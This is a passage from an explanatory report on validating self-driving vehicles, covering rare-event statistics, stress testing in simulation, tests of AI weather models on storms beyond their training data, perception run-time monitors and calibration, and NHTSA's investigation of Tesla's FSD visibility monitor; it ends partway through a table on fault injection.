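If the frequencies of the types follow a power law, the driving needed to halve the rate of new surprises depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose engineers rank the types from most to least common. If the frequency of the type at rank r is proportional to 1 ÷ r², halving the rate takes about four times as much driving. If it is proportional to 1 ÷ r^1.25, halving the rate takes about 32 times as much.

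Records of disengagements, in which a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode, allow a rough check. Engineers analyse them with reliability growth models. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, these models assume that each fault causes failures at random and that engineers try to repair it once it shows up. The models then extrapolate the trend in the gaps between failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Min and colleagues compared several growth curves on California's records in 2022 and found that reliability had grown for some manufacturers.

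In Koopman's second world the rate would have stayed almost flat, so this growth counts against the most extreme version of his argument. It is compatible with the mixed case, where the rate halves as the common types disappear and then stops falling. In the Musa-Okumoto model, one of the curves that Min and colleagues compared, returns diminish more gently. Frequent faults show up first, each repair achieves less than the one before, and in the long run halving the failure rate requires doubling the total mileage. Disengagements are weak evidence for any of these patterns, because most of them aren't dangerous and the rate depends partly on the roads and the test drivers. According to the 2020 study, the disengagement rate "is not a safety indicator".

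### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

A developer can find out more directly which of Koopman's worlds it is in by counting the types of surprise that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If N is the number of encounters and N₁ the number of types seen exactly once, then

chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

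Suppose the taxi fleet has logged 10,000 encounters with obstacles in the road and sorted them into types, 30 of which appear only once. The chance that the next obstacle is of a new type is about 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. This estimate comes from treating each logged encounter in turn as if it were the next one and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. The type is missing from the others for exactly 30 of the 10,000 encounters.

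The formula also works per mile. In Koopman's second world, 990 types appear only once in a billion miles, so the formula estimates one new surprise per 1.01 million miles. This matches the true figure in the last column. In his first world, almost no type appears only once, which correctly suggests that little is left to find.

The estimate's standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ N, where N₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If ten obstacle types appeared twice, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.44%. Good and Toulmin later extended the method to predict how many new types another 10,000 encounters would reveal. Their estimate is N₁ − N₂ + N₃ − N₄ and so on, which comes to about 22 if 30, 10, 4 and 2 types were seen once, twice, three times and four times. A developer can compare the expected number of new types with the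 cost of the extra driving.

These formulas assume that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones. A log from Phoenix in summer gives no estimate for Boston in January, or for a later surge in scooter use. The formulas also assume that encounters are independent, but in a power cut a thousand taxis may meet dead traffic lights on the same evening. Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that if 98% of them cope, 20 are still in trouble at once. The log then contains a thousand encounters with a type of situation that arose only once by chance. This makes the count of singletons too low, so the formulas underestimate the chance of meeting a new type. Counting each outage or storm as one encounter corrects much of this error.

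The result also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the obstacles. A wardrobe counts as a repeat of a sofa if "furniture" is one type, but nearly everything is new if every sofa is its own type. The analyst should set the categories before counting, and choose them so that one fix would plausibly deal with everything in a category.

Even with good categories, the log may omit hazards that the vehicle drove past without detecting. The estimate also gives only the chance of meeting something new, not whether it will be a harmless balloon or a flooded underpass.

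### Working through hazards on paper

Engineers can look for surprises before they happen by doing a structured hazard analysis, in which they work through what the vehicle is supposed to do and ask how each action could go wrong. ISO 21448 includes this analysis in its process, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) lists the stages of that process in order.

The team first describes the vehicle, its domain and its driving rules, and then lists hazardous behaviours. To find these, teams commonly apply a few fixed words to each function. For "brake for an obstacle", the words "not", "late", "too little" and "without reason" each give a different hazard. The team then judges how severe the harm could be and whether the people involved could prevent it. If either rating is in the lowest class, the risk counts as reasonable under the standard. Otherwise the team looks for causes, such as a camera that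 fails in glare, and changes the design until the estimated risk is acceptable. The team then tests the vehicle in known and unknown scenarios.

Applying the words "too little" to "stop for standing water" gives a vehicle that slows but doesn't stop, which is the defect in Waymo's flood recall. The match is easy to notice afterwards, but a thorough analysis produces hundreds of such entries, and the team has to decide which ones deserve a design change.

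The standard gives little help deciding when to stop. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for producing test scenarios, notes that they have to produce scenarios covering the whole operational design domain and foreseeable misuse. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but prescribes no figures. Counting scenarios isn't enough, since a hundred rare ones may matter less than a single common one. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) says that a team can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but has to use statistical tests to show that the risk from unknown ones is low.

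### Making rare failures common in simulation

Suppose the taxi fails on one trip in a million. In plain simulation, which draws trips at random as they would occur on the road, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is about

1 ÷ √(n × p),

where n is the number of runs and p the probability of failure. An error of 10% takes 100 failures and therefore about 100 million runs, of which 99,999,900 end uneventfully.

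Importance sampling replaces the natural mix of conditions with one that contains more trouble, and then corrects for the change. If f(x) is the natural probability of a scenario x and g(x) its probability in the altered mix, the estimate is

p ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) ÷ g(xᵢ),

where I is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. A scenario that the tester has made a thousand times more frequent counts for a thousandth as much.

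Suppose the taxi meets black ice on one trip in 10,000, fails on 1% of those trips, and never fails otherwise. If the tester puts ice into half the runs, one run in 200 ends in failure, and each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. About 20,000 runs are then enough for a 10% error, 5,000 times fewer than before.

The tester had to know about the ice, though. Suppose the taxi also fails on one trip in a million when spray from a lorry hides a merging motorcycle. The 20,000 runs include 10,000 without ice, which have only a 1% chance of showing this second failure. The tester will almost certainly report a rate of one in a million with a 10% error, when the true rate is two in a million. The calculation contains no sign of the mistake, so it makes sense to keep a good share of ordinary runs and to try several altered mixes.

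Climate scientists face the same problem with simulations that are slow and need a lot of computing power. They run many at once, stop those that are unlikely to produce an extreme event and copy the promising ones, adjusting each run's statistical weight to account for these changes. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast AI imitation of a climate model to predict which runs are promising. The physical model still computes the weather, so a poor prediction mainly wastes computing time.

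### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing doesn't require the tester to guess where the trouble lies. An algorithm controls everything around the vehicle, such as the pedestrian's steps and the noise in the sensors, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In the notation of *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), it tries to

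maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where s is the state of the simulation at each step, a is the disturbance that the algorithm chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions.

The search begins by resetting the simulator to a starting scene. At each step the algorithm picks a disturbance, and the simulator returns its probability and whether a failure has occurred. When the run ends, the algorithm receives a reward that is higher for more probable disturbances and much lower if no failure occurred. It repeats this many times and learns which disturbances lead to higher rewards, a process called reinforcement learning. A collision that needs three independent one-in-100 events has a probability of one in a million, so the reward steers the search toward one that needs a single one-in-10,000 event.

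Engineers first used adaptive stress testing on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to a simulated car with noisy sensors that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The search doesn't require access to the vehicle's code, so an outside tester can run it. A differential version in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) looks for events that make one system fail but not another. A company could run this version on its old and new software to find what an update has broken.

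The search often finds failures that no driver could have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of the car. It also tends to find the same type of failure repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the reward, and found a larger and more varied set of failures.

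Even a perfect search of this kind doesn't give the overall failure rate. If Koopman's second world is the real one, the most likely failure accounts for only one hundred-thousandth of the total. The method is useful for finding a defect to repair, but importance sampling is better for estimating the failure rate.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues combined the two aims in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained AI-controlled traffic to behave like ordinary drivers most of the time and to make a dangerous move, such as a sudden cut-in, when it was most likely to expose a weakness. The simulation records how much more often the traffic does this than real drivers would, so importance sampling can estimate the natural crash rate.

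Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this badly because most seconds of driving are uneventful, and the few informative moments get lost among them. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. They tested a real automated vehicle on test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic to what the vehicle perceived. They claimed the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. At that rate, the 100 million runs in the example above would fall to between 1,000 and 100,000.

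The speed-up lets the tester estimate the crash rate of the simulated traffic sooner. If the simulated drivers behave differently from real ones, even a precise estimate may be wrong for real traffic. Chen and colleagues argue that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they handle rare behaviour poorly.

All these searches can find only what the simulator can represent. If simulated water is just a shiny texture on the road, no algorithm will discover that it can carry a car away. Koopman makes the same point more bluntly in a slide, writing that simulation "only tests things you have thought of!"

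### Scenarios from generative models

Language models and other generative models might widen the range of situations tested, since they have been trained on far more accounts of strange events than any team of engineers could read. In *From Words to Collisions*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge how dangerous a driving scene was, identify the vehicle that posed the greatest risk and alter its path to make the scene more dangerous. They ran the altered scenes in a simple two-dimensional simulator. A pipeline like this can produce thousands of variations in a day, but it moves familiar vehicles around a familiar road. Waymo's world models can also change how a scene looks, for example by putting snow on Bourbon Street.

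Koopman expects that generated data will help with unusual combinations of ordinary things but won't be enough, because the models that generate it are statistical summaries of what people have recorded. The estimates in this section also don't apply to generated scenarios. A language model may produce scenarios with sofas on the road far more often than sofas appear on real roads, so counting singletons in its output measures the variety of that output rather than of real road situations.

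Weather researchers have gone further in checking such invented situations. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to calculate which small changes to the initial conditions would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The altered Fiona followed a similar track to Sandy but was stronger, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar outcomes for four other hurricanes. However, the weather model doesn't resolve the core of a hurricane, so the search can't be used to study what happens there.

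### Forecasting cyclones after training without them

None of these methods shows how a learned system will behave when it encounters something new. One way to find out is to remove every example of a known kind of event from the training data, then test the system on that kind of event. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. The "gray swan" of the title is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

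The full training set was a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second set, the researchers removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above on the five-point scale. This removed a quarter of the data. Having less data might itself make forecasts worse, so they made a third set by removing the same amount at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. A fourth set left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and a fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each set from different random starting points, and each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

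The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For each storm, every model made 51 forecasts from slightly different initial conditions. The models trained on all the data and those trained with random removals did fairly well but somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The models trained without strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts had the storm weakening at first and then staying above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the other two groups fell below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data.

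A forecaster comparing the models on the usual measures would have had no warning of the error. The models that predicted a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one was coming still tracked its path about as well as the others, and their average scores for global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones were also about the same.

Some knowledge did transfer between regions. Models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they matched the fully trained models on 3 of 13 storms. The training data also contained plenty of storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help at all because the physics is different. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released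 by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently.

This is the clearest experiment available on what a learned model does beyond its data, mainly because it includes a control with random removals. It covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the same of other AI weather models because they learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.

### What later forecasts have added

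The idea for the cyclone experiment came from the group's analysis of a real, unexpected storm, which was published later. In April 2024, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where the training data had never exceeded 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less rain than the old record.

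The researchers suspected that the models succeeded because they had learned from equally heavy storms elsewhere, which they call translocation, rather than by extrapolating from weaker storms, as it might seem. To test this, they trained GraphCast further on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm, while its wind forecast and global accuracy hardly changed. This fits their explanation well, but the test isn't quite as clean as the cyclone experiment, because the extra training taught the model that such storms stop at 30 mm, which is different from never having seen a heavier one.

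If driving software behaves like the weather models, training on floods in Houston could prepare a driverless taxi for a flood in San Antonio, but training only on puddles would not, however many were included. Nobody has shown that it does behave this way. A developer could check by training one version without any flooded roads and another without the flooded roads from a single city.

Results from later studies differ depending on what they measure. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, report that the leading European physical model consistently beat the AI models on record-breaking events. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts. One of them, FGN, predicted the location of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025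 better than the European physical ensemble, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. The comparison excluded twelve other storms because too few forecasts contained a recognisable cyclone. The accurate tracks are consistent with the findings of Sun and colleagues, whose deprived models also got the tracks right, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds aren't rare.

Adding training examples helps where they exist. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a system trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database. Its forecasts of storm strength were more accurate than those of a specialised regional model. The paper doesn't test the system on storms stronger than any in the database.

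*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) presents the most direct challenge. It trained a rainfall generator called StormGen without the most extreme storms in a region of Texas. For each withheld storm, StormGen received the first six hours of rain and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, and it generated 32 continuations. Many were longer and more intense than anything in the training data, and they extended towards the worst of the withheld storms. Because of the instruction, the experiment shows only that a generator can produce plausible storms beyond its record when told to. FourCastNet had to recognise from the weather alone that an ordinary cyclone was about to become catastrophic, and a vehicle approaching something new on the road must also recognise it without being told.

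## Detecting that conditions have become too difficult

If a taxi's domain ends at 8 mm of rain an hour, the taxi needs an on-board way to detect when rain exceeds that limit. A run-time monitor is software that runs alongside the driving system and continually estimates whether that system can still cope. A useful monitor raises an alarm in bad conditions, early enough for someone to act, and rarely raises false alarms.

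### What monitors measure

The simplest monitors check the sensors. If part of a camera image stays the same while the car is moving, something is probably stuck to the lens. Water and condensation blur fine detail, so software can also track edge sharpness. Tesla released updates to Actually Smart Summon, a feature that drives a parked car to its owner, that improved its detection of blocked cameras and its handling of snow and condensation. EVwire reports that the first update came less than two weeks after NHTSA announced an investigation of the feature. A blockage check won't detect a fog bank 100 m ahead, because the lens is clean.

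Other monitors estimate the weather itself, for example from a rain sensor, the wiper speed, or the laser light that droplets scatter back into the lidar. To estimate visibility, software can record the greatest distance at which it detects lane markings or parked cars, though this fails on an empty, unmarked road. Developers can also train a classifier on images labelled as fog, glare or dust, but it will work best on the kinds of conditions in its training data.

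Detectors of unfamiliar inputs don't need such a list. On the way to its answer, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. Engineers calculate the average m of these lists over the training images, along with the covariance matrix S, which describes how the numbers usually vary together. The monitor raises an alarm when

D² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

exceeds a limit. If z were a single number, D would be its distance from the average in standard deviations.

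However, an input's unfamiliarity can be a poor guide to its difficulty. A bus painted to look like an aquarium may differ greatly from the training images and still be easy to avoid. Dense fog may look familiar because it was common in the training data, even though no camera can see through it. Some detectors also misjudge what is unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to photographs of the kind they had been trained on.

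A fourth kind of monitor runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. NIST's simulated stop sign showed the weakness of this approach, since the monitor raises no alarm if all five detectors miss the sign. The monitor that needs the least extra computation uses the confidence score that the perception system already attaches to each detection, but a low score is a useful warning only if the scores reflect how likely detections are to be correct.

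### Measuring whether confidence is right

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of its detections with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N detections into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are correct, and confidence_b is their average confidence. The invented figures below are for 1,000 pedestrian detections in dry weather and 1,000 in fog.

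| Confidence bin | Dry: detections | Dry: average confidence | Dry: correct | Fog: detections | Fog: average confidence | Fog: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 300 | 60% | 40% |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 78% | 300 | 80% | 60% |
| 90–100% | 700 | 96% | 95% | 400 | 95% | 80% |

The error is 1.6 percentage points in dry weather and 18 in fog. Average confidence falls from 89% in dry weather to 80% in fog, while accuracy falls from 88% to 62%. A monitor that raises an alarm when average confidence drops below 75% would not raise one in the fog.

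A detector can also have a low calibration error but useless confidence scores. If it is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence for every detection, its calibration error is zero, but its scores can't separate good detections from bad ones. The calibration error also depends on how the scores are binned, particularly when some bins hold few detections. Most seriously for a vehicle, the calculation leaves out pedestrians the detector missed completely, because they have no confidence score.

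### Why confidence misleads in new conditions

A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two answers and scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

e^(z₁) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)).

Suppose a network can answer "clear road" or "vehicle", and it scores them 6 and 2 for an image of an overturned white trailer in haze. It then reports a clear road with 98% confidence. The formula that converts scores to confidence only compares the known answers with each other, and neither answer means that the image is unlike the training data. Adding a third answer for unfamiliar images helps only if the developers have suitable examples to train it with.

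Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing every score by a constant. They choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on images held back from training. With a constant of 2, the trailer's 98% confidence becomes 88%. But if the held-back images show only clear weather, the constant may be far too small for fog.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this and several other methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using image corruptions of increasing severity, among other shifts. Calibration worsened with every method as the corruption became more severe, and good calibration on clean images didn't reliably carry over to corrupted ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks generally held up best. This is a good reason to prefer ensembles to a single confidence score, but a developer still has to measure an ensemble's calibration in fog before relying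 on it there.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on cases with known answers to build a range, or a set of answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It does not adjust the network's confidence.

Suppose the taxi estimates the distance to pedestrians, and the developers have n cases, none of them used for training, in which they know the true distance. They sort the errors by size. To allow a miss rate of α, they take the error at position

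k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

and call it q. With 99 cases and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.4 m, the taxi reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 2.4 m. The range will contain the true distance in at least 90% of cases.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, but the range is wider.

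The condition about the source, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change their probabilities. Fog breaks this condition, but the taxi goes on reporting plus or minus 2.4 m even if its typical error has doubled, and nothing in the calculation reveals the problem. Consecutive video frames also break it, because 99 frames from one drive past one pedestrian are closer to a single case than to 99.

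Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 5% of cases are in rain, the range could contain the truth in 93% of dry cases and only 33% of rainy ones and still reach 90% overall. Developers can fix this by calculating a separate q for rain, provided that they have enough rainy cases and the taxi can tell that it is raining, which again requires the weather monitor.

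Statisticians have extended the method to changing conditions. One version gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new conditions, but it needs a good estimate of how much more common each kind of case has become, and no weighting can help if the old data contain no fog. Another version adjusts the allowed miss rate after every case:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α however the conditions change. The long run can be too long for a vehicle. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.45 percentage points, so it would take more than 20 misses in a row to bring it from 10% to zero. The method also has to learn the truth after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a taxi never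 learns the distance to a pedestrian it didn't detect.

### How many alarms are false

Every monitor has a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering it catches more bad conditions but also causes more false alarms, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch every bad condition. To compare monitors fairly, researchers therefore set each one's threshold so that it catches the same share of bad cases, usually 95%, and report the share of normal cases in which it also raises an alarm.

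A false-alarm rate of 1% at 95% detection sounds excellent, but its value in use depends on how common bad conditions are. If r is the share of minutes in which conditions are degraded, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

(d × r) ÷ (d × r + f × (1 − r)).

Suppose 1,000 out of a million minutes of driving are degraded. The monitor catches 950 of them, but it also raises false alarms in 1% of the other 999,000 minutes, or 9,990. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct. To make half of them correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without losing any detections. In a valley where one minute in twenty is foggy, 83% of the unchanged monitor's alarms would be correct. A test set that is half fog would make the alarms look even more reliable, so the tester has to calculate the share of correct alarms using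 the real proportion of foggy minutes.

Drivers who hear ten false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them or try to switch them off. The developers could alert the driver only when two monitors, say one for the camera and one for the lidar, both raise an alarm. If the monitors made independent errors at the rates above, they would jointly catch 90% of degraded minutes, and about 90% of their joint alarms would be right. The real gain will be smaller because errors are seldom independent. A wet windscreen or a low sun, for example, can disrupt several monitors at once. It also helps to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Slowing down a little does so little harm that a vehicle can do it on weak evidence and keep the loud alarm for cases in which degradation is nearly certain.

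### How early the warning has to come

A correct alarm is no use if it comes too late. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a main road needs about 82 m to stop after an alarm if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s². The car covers 37.5 m before the brakes act and another 25² ÷ (2 × 7), or 44.6 m, while braking.

If the monitor first warns the driver when visibility has dropped to 50 m, the car cannot stop in time for an obstacle at the limit of visibility. Only 12.5 m remain after the reaction time, and the car hits the obstacle at about 76 km/h. The driver should already have slowed to about 65 km/h by the time visibility is 50 m.

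Warning at 82 m wouldn't be enough either, because the calculation is optimistic in several ways. If the monitor averages its readings over two seconds to avoid false alarms, the car travels another 50 m in that time. Fog often leaves the road wet, and a friction coefficient of 0.4 alone increases the stopping distance to about 117 m. The calculation also uses the reaction time of a driver who is already watching the road. In an earlier investigation of a different system, Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA found that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 crashes it examined, so drivers who supervise automation evidently don't always use the time they have.

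A system can sometimes predict difficult conditions instead of waiting to detect them. A car can use the time, its position and the direction of the road ahead to calculate that it will face a low sun after the next bend. It can't predict a dust cloud this way, and it needs another source of information to determine whether clouds are blocking the sun. Testers should therefore record how far ahead of the hazard each correct alarm came, and report alarms that left time to stop separately from those that came too late.

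### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

The most detailed public record of an investigation into a monitor comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and a human driver was responsible for the car in every crash described here. NHTSA's concerns are allegations that it is still investigating, and it has not so far concluded that there is a defect.

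FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote at the time that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. During this change, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

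On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. She had left her car to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun (Transport Topics, *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*). Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled on undisclosed terms.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after finding four reports of crashes in which a car using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and examined whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). When the agency closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had narrowed its question to whether the monitor detected the loss of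 visibility and warned the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system didn't detect the problem or didn't alert the driver in time to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle in front or never detected it. Confidence scores can't cover this case, because the system gives no score to a car it hasn't detected.

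The agency raised the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the same day. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, partly because it adds newer model years. It also covers six more recent incidents that may be related. The upgrade could give NHTSA a basis for seeking a recall, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) noted.

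### Tesla's update and the nine crashes

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the Arizona crash. It later told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. The update might not have prevented those three crashes, since a driver alerted earlier might still not have had time to brake. If the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected would be 7% to 70%.

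The nine incidents are not a random sample. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints as a basis for the new stage. The agency learned of seven incidents from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from the manufacturer. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a crash file contains the monitor's failures but none of the drives on which a timely warning prevented a crash. Nine crashes therefore can't show what share of glare or fog the monitor catches.

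NHTSA's concerns cover the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The case against the updated version seems weaker, because the agency says in the same document that it doesn't know when Tesla deployed the update or which vehicles have it. The six recent incidents may provide better evidence.

Tesla's main public defence is that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. It has argued this to regulators and in court, as Newsday reported when covering a separate investigation of FSD. Tesla also says it has dealt with the technical problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In April 2026, executives said the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues and was still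 working with NHTSA.

The argument about the driver has some force in the Arizona crash, where the sun had already caused crashes that didn't involve FSD. But drivers can't see the camera images. A driver who has lowered the sun visor may see the road fairly well and not know that the software no longer detects the car in front. NHTSA's *Information Request* to Tesla in July notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to step in. The car's monitoring of the driver may be impaired too. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla's manual states that the cabin camera's monitoring won't activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. People tend to wear sunglasses in the same low sun that dazzles the cameras.

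Outsiders can't check Tesla's technical case. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of Tesla's first response secret permanently, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, because competitors could use them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response, from 2025, has no public version.

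### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA's public *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks for the monitor's counts of true and false alarms and of correct and missed detections, for both the older "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the newer "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks for the alarm thresholds, any changes to them, and the number of images of fog, glare and dust in the training and test data.

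Tesla also has to state how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long it stays engaged after the alert. At 25 m/s, the car travels 25 m during each second of that sequence.

NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reason isn't public, though a quieter alert would be a natural response to too many false alarms. The agency also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. It requests the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and asks whether public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" match what the system can do.

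Even complete answers wouldn't give NHTSA the mileage it would need to calculate a crash rate in glare or fog, because its letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. The letter defines reduced visibility as only conditions that the vehicle can't clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear ordinary rain. The investigation may therefore largely exclude ordinary night driving, where the detectors tested on Swiss images did worst.

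Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 questions were due on 12 August. The agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the crashes, the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false detections. The counts of true and false alarms were still due in August. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published the answers or announced an outcome, and in October Digital Trends still listed the March upgrade as the latest step in the investigation.

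## Testing whether a system stops safely and recovers

Tesla's monitor can alert the driver when the camera images are no longer good enough. A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so it needs fallbacks, which are prepared ways of continuing or ending a trip after something fails. Testers check these fallbacks by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. They record how far performance drops, which fallback the vehicle uses and how long it takes to return to normal service.

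### Faults and fallbacks

The tester first drives the route with everything working, to get a baseline. On the next run, a switch or test software causes one fault at a chosen moment. Instruments log when the vehicle detects the fault, what it does next, where it stops if it stops, and when it is driving normally again. The tester repeats each fault at several points on the route, because a lidar that fails on an empty straight road causes much less trouble than one that fails halfway through a left turn.

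| Fault | How to cause it | Fallback that should follow | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Cut the lidar's power | Other sensors at a lower speed | The vehicle keeps its speed |
| Lost map | Delete the next few streets, or shift them by a metre | Slow driving on live sensor data to a stopping place | The vehicle follows the shifted map out of its lane |
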